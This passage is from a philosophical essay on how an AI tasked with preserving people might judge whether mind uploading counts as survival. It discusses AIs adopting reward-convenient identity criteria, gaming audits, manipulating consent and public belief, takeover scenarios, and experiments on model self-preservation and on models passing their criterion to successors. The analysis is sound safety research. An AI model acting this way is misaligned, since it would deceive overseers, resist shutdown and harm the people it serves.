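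*Friendly Artificial Intelligence* (Tegmark, 2014) gives the example of an AI that must maximise the number of people whose souls go to heaven. The AI first encourages compassion and church attendance, but then it reaches a complete scientific understanding of human beings and finds that there are no souls. The same could happen to an AI whose concept of a person includes the further fact that Parfit rejects. If it decided that no such fact exists, it would have to choose a replacement. It could choose the brain, the organism or psychological continuity, and these would take different amounts of resources to protect.

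De Blanc proposes a mechanical way to translate. Let *O*₀ be the old model, *O*₁ the new one and *U* the goal, which gives a value to each state of *O*₀. The AI looks for a map φ that assigns each new state a probability distribution over old states, and then uses

$$U_{\text{new}}=U\circ\varphi,\qquad \varphi:O_1\to O_0.$$

It chooses φ and a second map in the other direction so that each model can simulate the other as closely as possible. Both models should predict the same effects from the AI's actions and the same sensor readings.

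De Blanc's test case is an agent that wants to stand at the right-hand end of a corridor. It believes the corridor has four locations, then discovers it has five. In the best of ten runs, the method matched the old right-hand end to the new one and split the extra middle location about evenly between the two old middle locations, so the agent still walked to the right. De Blanc calls the method ad hoc. It works only for models with a finite number of states and is impractical for large ones, and his program found several different maps that no small adjustment would improve.

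He doesn't apply the method to people, but an example shows what it would tend to do. Suppose the old model contains citizens who are awake, asleep or dead. Awake citizens answer questions, sleeping ones are silent until the AI rouses them, and dead ones never answer. The new model adds running emulations, which answer, and stored scans, which are files that stay silent until the AI starts them. A map that preserves all this behaviour treats a running emulation as an awake citizen and a stored scan as a sleeping one. The old goal gave sleeping citizens full value, so the new goal gives stored scans full value too.

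This translation matches things by what they do, much as the pattern view does, so it favors one answer about uploading regardless of the arguments. The result also depends on what the AI can detect. If its sensors can distinguish a voice produced by a throat from one produced by a loudspeaker, the emulation matches the awake citizen less well, and a different map may fit better.

A programmer who defines "person" carefully can still leave a gap. The mind-preserving score is a sum over the people who exist when the AI starts work, and Bayesian Investor's *Ontological Crises* (2018) shows that "exist now" can lose its clear meaning when an AI changes its theory of physics. It describes an AI that cares only about people who exist at present, built by somebody who thinks of time as Newton did. People from Earth have spread to distant galaxies, and the AI adopts relativity, which has no single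 present for places so far apart. Two instances of the AI moving at different speeds could differ by centuries over what counts as the present, and so disagree about whether to count someone, without disagreeing about any facts.

The AI could use its own frame of reference or fix a standard one. It could count only people whose births it could in principle have observed, or everyone whose birth it can no longer affect, which might include an astronomical number of distant descendants. The blog's author doesn't know which option he would want. If the AI had to keep everyone on its list alive, the shortest list would make its job easiest.

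*Which values are stable under ontology* includes a more optimistic view. When people learned that human beings are collections of atoms, they didn't stop valuing one another, but redefined what they valued in the new terms. This is true and a good reply to Tegmark's suggestion that any goal based on our present understanding might turn out to be undefined. But learning about atoms didn't change anyone's opinion about who was still alive, and people could keep their everyday concept of a person and ignore the physics. An AI that can upload people has to extend that concept to cases where the possible extensions conflict, and by then it may know what it would have to give up under each one.

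### Conclusions that training rewards

Developers often train AI systems by rewarding good results without checking every step of the reasoning behind them. That could bias an AI's philosophy. Suppose an AI at first argues its way to "uploads survive" half the time and to "uploads die" the other half. When it concludes that they survive, it adopts the cheap plan and earns a reward of 1. When it concludes that they die, it adopts the expensive plan and earns 0.8. If each round of training multiplies the odds of a conclusion by its reward, the odds in favour of survival after ten rounds are

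$$\left(\frac{1}{0.8}\right)^{10}\approx 9.3,$$

which is a probability of about 90%. These figures are invented, and real training is messier, but the direction of the effect doesn't depend on them.

An AI produced by this process would sincerely believe in its criterion. It might also argue for it well, since Parfit and Chalmers have already written most of the arguments it would need. An auditor who read its reasoning would find respectable arguments and no sign of why the AI found them more convincing than the replies. The bias would be a reason to give the AI's opinion little weight as evidence, but not a reason to think the arguments are bad.

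Nobody can train an AI on real uploads today, so training is unlikely to produce a bias about uploads in particular any time soon. It could produce a more general habit much earlier. If an AI earns more reward whenever it interprets an ambiguous word in whichever way helps it finish the task, it may later interpret "alive" the same way.

Tegmark compares an AI's goals with the desires that evolution gave people. A taste for sweet things helped our ancestors avoid starvation, but diet drinks now satisfy it without providing any food. An AI that learned to value the signs of survival, such as a familiar voice on the telephone, could likewise satisfy itself with the signs alone. Tegmark's other example, contraception, fits less well. People who use it don't share the "goal" of passing on their genes, and they don't believe that they are having children. An AI like that would have abandoned its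 goal, while Gamma believes that it is achieving its goal.

### Whether a competent AI would notice

In a 2013 argument about a related danger, one person interested in Friendly AI worried that an AI might accept the pattern view and destructively upload everybody, and that the view might be wrong. An upload could convince someone's friends and still fall short in ways that person would notice from the inside. Destroying the original would remove the only one who could make the comparison, and if this happened to the whole species, nobody would be left to discover the mistake.

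A defender of Friendly AI replied that any AI that was truly Friendly would see this risk too. If it was unsure whether an operation preserved what people valued, it would gather information and avoid doing anything rash. The defender added that people would have talked to uploads and lived alongside them for a long time before anyone considered uploading the whole species. Another participant answered that nobody can easily tell whether an AI is Friendly before running it. The defender called this a separate problem, since building a Friendly AI is extremely hard in any case.

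It is a more general problem, but it isn't separate from this one. The defender's reply works only if the AI has doubts to act on. Alpha might have some, but training could have removed Gamma's because doubt kept leading it to the expensive plan. Gamma would then be as confident as an AI that had solved the problem. Living alongside uploads wouldn't give Gamma a reason to reconsider, since the uploads would remember the right things whether or not they were the original people.

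### What the cheap reading saves

The strength of the pressure would depend on how many resources a convenient criterion saves. *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, gives rough guesses for an extreme case in which misaligned AIs have seized effectively all power and are expanding into space. Preserving the Earth would probably reduce the resources they eventually control by less than one billionth, mostly by delaying their expansion. Keeping people only as uploads might reduce those resources by about one trillionth. Keeping people physically alive in shelters while destroying the rest of the biosphere would fall somewhere between the two. The notes describe the subject as very speculative.

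On these guesses, uploading everyone could save up to 99.9% of the resources needed to preserve them, but that would still be less than a billionth of the AIs' total resources. A natural objection is that no AI would bother uploading people for so little. An AI that cared enough to store people's brains could also spare the resources to leave them alone, especially since most would say they wanted to keep their bodies.

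This reply is persuasive for an AI that gives even a little weight to what people want. It doesn't apply to a pure maximiser whose score treats uploads and living bodies as equally good, because such an AI takes any saving, however small. Whether people kept their bodies would then depend mainly on whether the AI had another reason to leave them as they were.

The case is different when an AI cares very little about keeping people in existence. Suppose it would give up one part in 100 billion of its resources to do so, but keeping living brains would take at least one part in 10 billion. If its criterion is brain-based, preserving people takes more than it is willing to give up, and they all die. If it counts uploads, it can preserve everyone using a tenth of what it is willing to give up. Anyone who thinks people survive uploading should hope this AI has the criterion that counts uploads.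 The notes treat an upload as a death if the person would object to it on reflection.

The saving could also be much larger than a billionth. Redwood Research mentions AIs so impatient that they would lose far more than one part in a million from a month's delay, and AIs racing one another that can't agree to slow down. The government's AI in the opening case has seized nothing and has only an ordinary national budget. Food, housing and hospitals would take up a large part of that budget.

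After uploading people, an AI might save more resources by simplifying the emulations a little at a time, checking after each step that they still gave the right answers, until it was running something closer to a diary model than to a person. One reader of the notes expects a worse result. He thinks an AI that took over with some trace of concern for humans in its goals would almost always end up running low-fidelity simulated people who praised its work all day.

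### Humanity without humans

If an instruction refers to humanity instead of to each citizen, the AI has to decide who belongs to humanity. Sauchelli (2025) points out in *Artificial Intelligence, Personal Ontology, and Existential Risks* that writers on existential risk rarely define "humanity" or "us" in detail. Some of their definitions are very broad. Nick Bostrom's covers the extinction of "Earth-originating intelligent life" and the drastic, permanent loss of its potential. Toby Ord says that if we create new kinds of moral agents, "humanity" should include them.

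According to Sauchelli, animalism implies that an AI that isn't biological can't be one of us, even if "us" includes species descended from ours. If such AIs replaced every human being, we would be extinct. A psychological theorist who is also a functionalist may have to say that AIs with consciousness and the right kind of mental continuity might count as some of us, and that we might not be extinct in a world containing only them. Sauchelli imagines an engineered pandemic that kills every human being through no fault of the AIs. Someone with this view could think it better that the AIs survived than that they perished too.

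The psychological approach can sometimes be the stricter one. Sauchelli notes that, under it, an event that broke everybody's chains of memory might count as an existential catastrophe even if every human body survived. He doubts that present AI systems could count as some of us, because he isn't convinced that digital systems can have the kind of consciousness that characterises people.

He discusses how to define a risk, not what an AI might do with the definition. But if an AI with the goal of keeping humanity in existence used the inclusive definition and counted itself as a member of humanity, it could achieve the goal simply by staying switched on.

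The inclusive definition also doesn't settle whether a particular person has survived. A newborn baby is one of us but doesn't continue anybody who has died. An AI could likewise be one of us without being Ruth, Nora or any other citizen. A mind-preserving objective sums over particular people, so an AI can't satisfy it just by counting as one of us, provided that the designer identifies those people individually.

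### What language models say about survival

Some recent experiments hint at which criteria present AI systems express. *How different LLMs answered PhilPapers 2020 survey* asked five language models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, how they would answer questions from a later edition of the philosophers' survey if they had opinions. One model chose the psychological view of personal identity and said that people survive teletransportation. All five models are now old, and an answer like this may only repeat what is common in a model's training text.

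A model's impression of what experts think is also unreliable. Shi and Haupt (2026), in *The Collapse of Heterogeneity in Silicon Philosophers*, found that philosophers simulated by language models agree with each other much more than real philosophers do, partly because the models give specialists in the same field very similar views. An AI that relied on its own impression of expert opinion might therefore conclude that philosophers had nearly settled the question of uploading, when they are divided.

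Hao and Ho (2026) studied what models say about their own survival in *The Role of Self-Concept In Language Models*. They trained separate versions of five openly available models to give different accounts of what "I" refers to. One version of each model learned that it was its weights, and others learned that they were their model family, their goal, their preferences or the particular process now running. Each version learned from 1,200 short questions and answers. These stated what the model was and when it would end, but they expressed no wishes or intentions and didn't say that ending would be bad.

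The researchers then told each model that a maintainer wanted to shut down its deployment, meaning its running process and its copy of the weights, and hand the work to either an identical or an unrelated substitute. They separately asked whether an identical deployment would be the model itself. The table shows the averages across the five models.

| What the model learned to call "I" | Says an identical deployment is itself | Accepts an identical substitute | Accepts an unrelated substitute |
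|---|---:|---:|---:|
| No extra training | under 1% | 47% | 58% |
| Its weights | 70% | 74% | 18% |
| Its model family | 39% | 74% | 28% |
| Its goal | 80% | 95% | 52% |
| Its preferences | 83% | 84% | 13% |
| The running process | 0% | 11% | 5% |

A model that had learned to identify with its weights usually accepted deletion if the same weights existed elsewhere and usually refused if they didn't. A model that had learned to identify with the running process refused in both cases. A small amount of text about what "I" means therefore changed which events the models treated as a loss, although the text contained no instructions about what to prefer.

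The models also tended to pass their criterion on. When Hao and Ho let them adjust the training data for a successor, the models chose in 67% to 88% of responses, depending on the version, to increase the share of examples that taught their own account of "I". So an AI might inherit its criterion from an earlier AI, whatever first led that AI to hold it.

The models gave multiple-choice answers about imaginary situations, and Hao and Ho trained each version only once. Their results show that a model's identity criterion can change what it chooses. None of these experiments shows an AI adopting a criterion because it stood to gain from doing so, which is what a convenient criterion requires.

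### Two tests

Developers could look for that effect by checking whether an AI's verdict changes when only the costs change. They would describe the same destructive upload to many fresh copies of an AI, telling half that emulations are cheaper to maintain than bodies and half that they are more expensive. They should ask each copy whether the citizen survives, not what it ought to do, because cost is a good reason to prefer one plan to another. Suppose that, with 1,000 copies in each group, 80% say the citizen survives when emulations are cheaper and 45% say so when they are more expensive. Chance alone would rarely produce a gap of more than four or five points, so the cost has influenced the verdict.

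The same AI should also face cases in which its criterion is a burden. If it counts an emulation of Ruth as Ruth when this lets it close her hospital ward, it should still do so when somebody has to pay for the emulation's electricity.

However, Gamma's criterion could still be a convenient one even if its answers stayed the same. Gamma might have formed its view while uploading was cheap and kept it rigidly when prices changed. To detect this, developers could train copies of one model in settings that differ only in which procedure is cheap, then compare their verdicts. Hao and Ho have shown that researchers can compare many versions of the same base models in this way. An AI that recognised the test could still deliberately keep its answers consistent.

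Another test is whether the AI applies the same criterion to itself. If it says that a citizen survives a destructive upload, would it also say that it would itself survive being deleted and then restarted from a record?

The two cases have to match closely. In Hao and Ho's experiment, the models without extra training almost never said that an identical deployment was them. Someone who accepts the non-branching clause could consistently give that answer and still say that people survive teletransportation. The other deployment was running at the same time, as DigiDave does alongside BioDave, while an ordinary teletransporter leaves only one traveller. Programs are also routinely moved to new chips, which has never happened to a person, so a criterion that requires the normal cause might count the AI as surviving and the citizen as dead. The cases would match more closely if engineers deleted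 the AI and built a different kind of network from a record of its internal workings.

If an AI said that people survive a procedure but that it would not survive a closely matched one, it should have to explain the difference to its auditors, and a convenient criterion would be one of the likelier explanations. Auditors could conclude less from matching answers, because an AI could be equally lenient about both cases. According to Hao and Ho, OpenAI's published specification says its models should not pursue self-preservation as an end in itself. A model that follows it may agree to its own deletion because it doesn't mind ending, so auditors have to ask whether it would survive rather than whether it would object.

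## Acting while the criterion is unsettled

An AI could pass every test of whether it chose its criterion for convenience and still not know which criterion is correct. It would have to choose treatments for dying people anyway, and philosophers could not give it an agreed answer.

### How philosophers answer

In 2020, 1,785 philosophers completed a survey of their views. PhilPapers' *Survey Results* gives the percentage who accepted or leaned toward each answer. Some people endorsed several answers, so a row can add up to more than 100%.

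| Question | Number who answered | Answers |
|---|---:|---|
| Personal identity | 1,615 | Psychological view 44%, biological view 19%, further-fact view 15%, other 32% |
| Teletransporter (new matter) | 1,575 | Survival 35%, death 40%, other 26% |
| Mind uploading (brain replaced by digital emulation) | 1,016 | Survival 27%, death 54%, other 19% |

More philosophers answered that teletransportation is death than that it is survival, the reverse of the 2009 result Chalmers cites. But PhilPapers warns against comparing the two sets of figures, because the surveys covered different populations.

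The philosophers were more pessimistic about surviving uploading than about surviving teletransportation. One reason may be that a teletransported traveller still has a living brain, whereas people can doubt that an emulation is conscious. In the same survey, 39% accepted or leaned toward the view that some future AI systems are conscious, and 27% rejected it or leaned against it. Some of the "death" answers may therefore reflect doubts about consciousness rather than views about identity.

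Specialists don't agree either. *2020 PhilPapers Survey Results*, a forum post breaking down the answers, reports that among 91 philosophers of mind at departments like those in the 2009 survey, 34% chose survival for uploading and 52% chose death. Across the whole survey, 5% called the uploading question too unclear to answer and 4% said there was no fact of the matter.

If an AI ignored everyone who chose neither survival nor death, it would get a credence (a degree of confidence) of about one in three that people survive uploading. This is crude, because a share of votes isn't a probability. Still, a credence near zero or one would be hard to justify.

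### Maximising expected survivors

The AI could give each criterion a credence and choose the plan with the most expected survivors:

$$E(a)=\sum_{R}p(R)\,N_R(a).$$

Here *p(R)* is the credence in criterion *R*, and *N<sub>R</sub>(a)* is the number of people who survive plan *a* if *R* is correct. Suppose 100 people are dying and the AI can either upload them or do nothing. If its credence that people survive uploading is one in three, uploading gives about 33 expected survivors, while doing nothing or waiting for certainty gives none.

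A simpler policy would be to act on whichever criterion the AI finds most credible. Gustafsson, in *Second Thoughts About My Favourite Theory*, argues that the same policy for moral theories can lead to a series of choices that is worse in expected moral value according to every theory the person finds at all credible. Something similar could happen with identity criteria. Suppose that on Monday the AI slightly favours the brain-based view. It can save either ten emulations or one patient with Alzheimer's disease, whose brain still supports consciousness but whose psychological continuity has broken. Only the patient counts on that view, so it saves her. By Tuesday, new arguments have led it to slightly favour psychological continuity, and it can save either one emulation or ten such patients. It saves the emulation. An AI that maximised expected survivors would have made the opposite choice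 both times, which would have resulted in ten survivors instead of one by either criterion.

The rule becomes alarming when one plan is much cheaper than another. Suppose that keeping a citizen physically alive costs 1,000 times as much as uploading them, which is roughly the ratio in Redwood Research's guesses. A country has a million citizens, and the AI has enough resources either to keep 1,000 of them in their bodies or to upload everyone. If *p* is its credence that people survive uploading, uploading wins when

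$$1{,}000{,}000\,p>1{,}000,\quad\text{that is, when } p>0.001.$$

If keeping someone alive physically costs a thousand times as much as uploading them, the AI uploads everyone unless it is at least 99.9% sure that uploading kills them, and nobody could become that sure by reading the literature. The AI wouldn't need to choose a convenient identity criterion, because the difference in cost would openly decide the matter. It uploads people whenever their chance of surviving the upload exceeds the cost of an upload divided by the cost of keeping them physically. If physical upkeep cost only ten times as much, that threshold would be 10%.

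If the AI had enough resources to keep everyone alive in their bodies, uploading would not produce more survivors. But an AI whose goal adds up years of survival would seldom have enough, because it could nearly always use spare resources to extend somebody's life.

If the credence that people survive uploading is one in three, uploading the country is at least defensible, because 999,000 people would die under the other plan. If the credence is only 0.2%, the rule still recommends uploading, since 2,000 expected survivors is more than 1,000, but there is a 99.8% chance that nobody survives. A mistake about the criterion would kill everyone at once, unlike computer failures, which would kill a few emulations at a time. A cautious government might keep 500 citizens in their bodies and upload 500,000 to make sure that somebody survived. The rule would never recommend this split, because it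 gives no extra weight to avoiding the worst outcome.

An unlikely criterion can also dominate the calculation if it assigns large scores. Suppose the AI has 1% credence that every running branch counts as a survivor and 99% credence that a copied person counts once. Running 1,000 copies of Nora then has an expected score of 0.99 + 10 = 10.99, so the AI would let nine other citizens die to free the computers. Makins discusses this problem, called "swamping", for decisions between moral theories in *Suppositional Desires and Rational Choice Under Moral Uncertainty*. He proposes asking how much one would want an option if a theory were true, instead of how much value the theory gives it. Someone who became convinced that every branch counts might still not want a thousand Noras a thousand times as much as one. This helps, but the result depends on whose desires the AI uses. If it uses its own,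 training could have biased them just as it could bias a criterion.

*An analysis of decision-making under uncertainty about personal identity*, a forum post, draws the more radical conclusion that anyone who is unsure where one subject ends and another begins must extend even selfish concern to other beings. If an AI accepted this, it might count each stranger as a small fraction of Ruth, and enough strangers could outweigh her. A goal meant to protect particular people would then be close to a goal about totals across all people.

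### Requiring survival on every serious criterion

A more cautious AI would do something to a person only if they would survive it on every criterion that it took seriously. If $\mathcal{S}$ is the set of serious criteria, the score is

$$s(i,t)=\min_{R\in\mathcal{S}}s_R(i,t).$$

Suppose the set of criteria requires the same living organism, enough of the same brain, and psychological continuity. Together, these criteria rule out most of the abuses that each allows alone. Destructive uploading fails the brain test, and so does destroying the cerebrum while keeping the body alive. Replacing the widow's memories in one night fails the psychological test. A bias toward one criterion would also do less harm, because the others would still rule out the easy plan.

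Some abuses would still be possible. The AI could edit the widow a tenth at a time unless the designer added one of the repairs for stepwise editing. It could also put citizens into permanent comas if the memories stored in an unconscious brain are enough for psychological continuity.

Deciding which criteria are serious is also hard. The further-fact view has nearly as much support among philosophers as the biological view. On one version, a person is a soul, and nobody could check whether a soul had survived even an ordinary anaesthetic. An AI that required proof that the soul survives would have to forbid surgery under anaesthetic. The designer would need to leave out criteria that the AI can't check, even though they could be true.

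The cautious AI fails worst when people are about to die. *From Carbon to Silicon*, a thesis, imagines a patient with hours to live after a car crash. Doctors can either upload her mind and use it to run a new body, or attempt a dangerous transplant of her brain into a new body. The thesis favors the upload, arguing that functional and psychological continuity constitute identity. The cautious AI would forbid both procedures, and she would then die by every criterion. It would reject the upload because it doesn't preserve her brain, and the transplant because an animalist can say that it moves an organ and leaves the patient behind.

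The transplant could easily be the better gamble for someone unsure about identity, since brain theorists and psychological theorists would both count a success as survival. Suppose she thinks she has a one in three chance of surviving an accurate upload and an 80% chance of surviving a successful transplant. If the upload is certain to be accurate, the transplant gives her a better chance of survival as long as it works more than about 42% of the time.

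In *Killed by Bad Philosophy*, the neuroscientist Kenneth Hayworth imagines people in 2110 asking why their grandparents refused brain preservation and uploading, and concluding that bad philosophy killed them. Hayworth writes as if science had settled the question, but the philosophical dispute remains. His complaint is fairer when applied to a rule that lets a person die by every criterion of identity because preservation and uploading might not count as survival under one of them.

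How much someone risks by uploading depends on their alternatives. An article from the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies recounts a debate about this between the philosophers Nicholas Agar and Neil Levy. Agar thinks uploading would be irrational because it destroys the person if computers can't have minds, and by the time anyone can upload, other technologies may offer long biological lives. If *p* is the probability that the upload works, *a* the value of life as an upload and *b* the value of staying biological, uploading has the higher expected value only when *pa* > *b*.

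Levy objects that Agar judges the benefits from the position of people today and the risks from the position of future people who already live very long lives. Someone's starting point can change which gamble is sensible. Most people would take a certain £1 million over a 1% chance of £150 million, but a multimillionaire might not. Similarly, a healthy woman who expects another 40 years would need *p* to be above 10% before an upload lasting 400 years offered her more expected years, and she might reasonably demand much better odds. Almost any probability would be enough for a woman with six hours left to live.

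This suggests a weaker rule, under which the AI may act if, by every serious criterion, the person would die no earlier than they otherwise would have. Once the crash victim had died by the bodily and brain criteria, the AI could scan her brain and start an emulation. But an AI that ran the hospitals could exploit this rule by neglecting people until they were close to death and then uploading them cheaply. The comparison should therefore be with when they would have died if the AI had given them good ordinary care.

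### Letting each person decide

The AI could instead let each person's informed judgement settle their own case. Ryan Greenblatt, who wrote Redwood Research's notes on AI takeover, defines death in roughly this way. He counts an upload as a death unless the person consented to it or would be fine with it on reflection. He also counts changes made without informed consent if the person would consider them as bad as death, or if they turn the person into somebody extremely different. His example is an AI that rewires everyone's brain to make them approve of it.

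This approach gives people authority over a question that matters more to them than to anyone else and that experts can't answer for them. Ruth can have an emulation if she thinks it would be her, or keep her brain if she doesn't. The approach also allows for people who don't want to continue indefinitely. In a PhilPapers survey question answered by 1,113 philosophers, 45% said they would choose immortality and 41% said they wouldn't.

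Greenblatt's definition is better at identifying wrongs than at determining who still exists. Suppose the AI uploads two citizens without asking, by the same procedure and equally accurately, and only one of them would have approved. By his definition, only the other has died, though the two differ only in their opinions. He also counts an upload as a death if the person objects because they strongly dislike what happens to them afterwards. But someone who dislikes her life as an emulation has presumably survived the upload. Greenblatt was estimating how many people a takeover would kill, and for that purpose it makes sense to include outcomes that people would consider as bad as death.

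Consent normally makes an act permissible, but it doesn't make the act succeed. Signing a consent form doesn't make a patient survive an operation. If the brain-based view is correct and Ruth agrees to a destructive upload, the upload kills her even though she agreed to it. The AI might have done nothing wrong, but it would still be false to report that she was alive.

Some philosophers think that people's attitudes help determine whether they persist. In *Asymmetric Personal Identity*, Theodore Sider imagines people called Backward Lookers, who are indifferent to their future wellbeing and form no intentions. He suggests that they have pasts but no futures. If he is right, approving of an upload might help make it a case of survival. But building this view into an AI's goal would be dangerous, because the AI could end people's futures without penalty by first making them stop caring about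 them. It is also hard to believe that if a Backward Looker burns his hand tomorrow, the pain won't be his.

It is safer to treat consent as deciding who may take the risk. Even then, some people can't give it. A baby has no opinion about uploading, and what she would accept on reflection depends on the adult she becomes, and so on how the AI raises her. She would probably approve of uploading if she grew up among emulations but not if she grew up among people who feared it, so the AI could make either prediction come true. The AI could keep healthy children in their bodies until they were old enough to choose. If a baby is dying, her parents have to decide what is best for her, which requires estimating how likely the emulation is to be her.

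Suppose a woman of sixty signs a request to be uploaded if she ever develops dementia. At eighty she has dementia and seems content, but the scanner frightens her. If the brain-based view is correct, she is the woman who signed, but carrying out her request would kill her. If psychological connectedness is what matters, an emulation could preserve what is left of her mind, but she has few connections to the woman who signed. So her request has the least authority on the view that gives the strongest reason to upload her. An accurate emulation would also have dementia unless the AI edited it. The AI should probably respect her fear and not scan her, because it can't undo the destruction of her brain.

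The AI may also have influenced the judgement it asks for. A designer can require approval from someone whose wishes the AI hasn't edited, but the AI could still influence that person through its choice of words, as Williams's two descriptions of one procedure suggest. Suppose 70% of citizens agree when the AI offers to move them into a new body, and 40% agree when it describes the same procedure as destroying their brains and starting emulations. Then between 10% and 40% would agree under both descriptions. The designer could accept consent only from those people, and have somebody other than the AI explain the choice. That still wouldn't be enough if the AI had made refusal miserable, for instance by making people choose between a crowded shelter and a luxurious life as an emulation.

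The phrase "on reflection" creates a further risk, because an AI could decide for itself what people would conclude and never ask them. To predict Ruth's conclusion accurately, the AI might even have to simulate her in such detail that it had already emulated her. When someone can answer, the AI should need their actual consent.

### Waiting and testing

The AI could also delay anything it can't undo and develop nondestructive methods first. If it scans Ruth without harming her brain, a mistake about identity doesn't kill her. Delay also gives people time to improve the scanners and the arguments, and it does very little harm to healthy citizens.

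Nondestructive trials would show whether emulations were accurate. Engineers could ask Ruth's emulation about events she had never written down, and could compare its decisions with hers. But accuracy is only part of the question:

$$P(\text{survives})=P(\text{accurate})\times P(\text{survives}\mid\text{accurate}).$$

If the AI thinks an emulation has a one in two chance of being accurate, and that a person has a one in three chance of surviving if the emulation is accurate, then the person's overall chance of surviving is one in six. Perfect results in every trial would raise that chance to at most one in three.

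Asking the emulation can't remove the remaining doubt, because it would claim to be Ruth in either case, as Dave₁₀₀ would claim to be Dave. By Bayes' theorem, the odds after hearing the report are

$$\frac{P(\text{Ruth}\mid\text{report})}{P(\text{not Ruth}\mid\text{report})}=\frac{P(\text{Ruth})}{P(\text{not Ruth})}\times\frac{P(\text{report}\mid\text{Ruth})}{P(\text{report}\mid\text{not Ruth})}.$$

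Both hypotheses predict the report equally well, so the last fraction is 1 and the odds don't change.

The Ruth who still has her brain can't settle the matter either. *Nondestructive Mind Uploading and the Stream of Consciousness* (Wiley, 2023) describes a common interpretation of this kind of procedure, in which the stream of consciousness continues only in the original body and the emulation starts a new one. Ruth might well agree, since she would wake up in her own body and feel nothing that the emulation felt. But her experience would be the same if she had branched into two people, because neither would feel what the other felt and both would remember being her.

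The trials might still change people's minds. Living alongside uploads, as the defender in the 2013 exchange expected people to do, could make them comfortable with uploading without giving them any evidence that it was safe. Each trial would also create a new being, and if that being was conscious, the engineers couldn't simply delete it when the trial ended.

Delay does the most harm to people who are already dying. In a country of ten million people where 1% die each year, a one-year wait means that 100,000 people die without the chance to upload. If the technology works and the credence that an upload is the same person is one in three, that is about 33,000 expected survivors lost. An AI that waits for philosophers to agree may wait indefinitely. Among philosophers who answered both the 2009 and 2020 surveys, most shifts in opinion were under 2%. So delay is a good policy for healthy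 citizens, but when someone's brain is about to decay, waiting can't be undone either.

### Leaving it to social practice

Most of this reasoning assumes there is a fact about survival for the AI to discover or get wrong. Bamford and Danaher (2017), in *Transfer of Personality to a Synthetic Human (‘Mind Uploading’)*, argue that personal identity is largely a social construct. They distinguish two kinds of social construction. Society causes some things to exist, such as wristwatches, which would still be watches if the society that made them collapsed. Other things depend on people's continued acceptance. For example, a prime minister holds office only while people accept the procedures that gave her the job. Bamford and Danaher think society mainly constructs people's sense of who they are in the first way, and their relationships, rights and duties in the second.

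Bamford and Danaher's main example is the Dalai Lama. When one dies, Tibetan Buddhists search for the child in whom he has been reborn. Among other things, they consider any instructions he left, what the child says about a previous life, and whether the child recognises the dead man's possessions. The dead man's disciples then bring the child up in the role. He learns about his predecessor's life from other people and comes to see it as his own. Bamford and Danaher don't share the religious belief, but they think the example shows that a society can maintain one identity across several bodies without any technology.

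Conventionalists are clearly right about part of the problem. Somebody has to decide whether Ruth's emulation owns her house, is married to her husband and owes her debts, and no brain scan could reveal the answers. If some questions about survival are empty, as Parfit thought, a convention may be the only way to answer them. At least one philosopher, whose answers appear in PhilPeople's *My Survey Responses*, combines conventionalism about identity with the view that people survive uploading.

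Bamford and Danaher disagree about how far to take their thesis. Bamford thinks there is no objective truth about which human has which identity, only people's beliefs. Danaher thinks the thesis may leave something out, because a hermit who had spent his whole life alone would still have some identity, though a much poorer one than most people have.

If the AI accepts whatever society believes, it matters who controls those beliefs, because the AI could shape them itself. Bamford and Danaher list features that would make a transfer more credible, including a new body that resembles the old one, little or no gap in time, gradual replacement and no abrupt changes. They also point out that supporters could promote the idea to increase public acceptance. An AI could do all of this, for example by giving emulations lifelike bodies and promoting positive portrayals of uploads in schools and films.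 It could then report truthfully that society considers everyone alive, having itself led society to adopt that convenient criterion.

A purely social criterion might not require emulations. According to Bamford and Danaher, most of a person's identity outside their own head survives their death in other people's memories, and it can keep changing as those people talk. An AI that counted this as survival could let everyone in a village die except one archivist who remembered them all.

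A woman also can't learn from social practice whether she will experience anything after the AI destroys her brain. If everyone else in the country believed that she would survive, their belief might settle her emulation's legal rights, but it wouldn't entitle the AI to scan her against her will. A legislature that the AI doesn't influence could reasonably decide what rights uploads have and let each person decide whether to become one.

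### A dying patient who cannot be asked

An unconscious man arrives at a hospital after a crash. Nobody knows who he is, and he will die within six hours whatever the surgeons do. The AI can destroy his brain now to make an upload, preserve his brain once his heart has stopped, or do neither and let him die. Someone might later be able to restart or scan a preserved brain.

| Rule | What it recommends for him |
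|---|---|
| Maximise expected survivors | Upload or preserve him, depending on the odds |
| Survival on every serious criterion | Don't upload him now; the weaker version allows preservation |
| His own informed judgement | No answer without evidence of what he wanted |
| Delay irreversible acts | Preserve him |
| Social practice | Follow whatever rules already exist for unidentified patients |

Suppose there is a one in four chance that someone will eventually restart a well-preserved brain, and that if they can't, they will scan it instead. Count a restarted brain as certain survival, and give uploads a one in three chance of being survivors. If *q* is the chance that preservation keeps the brain's structure intact, his chance of surviving is

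$$q\left(\frac14+\frac34\cdot\frac13\right)=\frac q2.$$

An accurate upload now gives him a one in three chance of surviving, so preservation is better if *q* is above two thirds. In that case it gives the highest expected number of survivors. It also doesn't bring his death forward on the bodily or brain criteria, and it leaves time to find out who he was. His sister might turn up and say that he had always wanted to be uploaded, or that his religion forbade it. The AI could still arrange a burial for a preserved brain, but it couldn't restore one that had decayed.

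The rules conflict if preservation doesn't work and a scan must begin while he is alive. Maximising expected survivors favours uploading him. The every-criterion rule forbids it, because on the brain-based view the AI would be killing him six hours early. Doctors can treat an unconscious patient on the assumption that he would want to live, but the AI would also have to assume that he would regard being uploaded as living, a view that only 27% of the surveyed philosophers held. The emulation could later say it was glad, but the man still wouldn't have consented before the scan.

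Uploading him still seems the better choice, as long as nothing suggests that he would have refused. If people survive uploading, he could gain decades of life. If they don't, he loses a few hours that he would have spent unconscious, and the AI has to care for a new person who has his memories and may not want them. A healthy citizen would be risking decades on the same one-in-three chance, so this reasoning doesn't justify uploading anyone else without consent. A doctor independent of the AI should confirm that the man is dying and that nothing else can save him. The AI should then report him to the government as uploaded, with his survival unknown, and not count him among the people it has kept alive.
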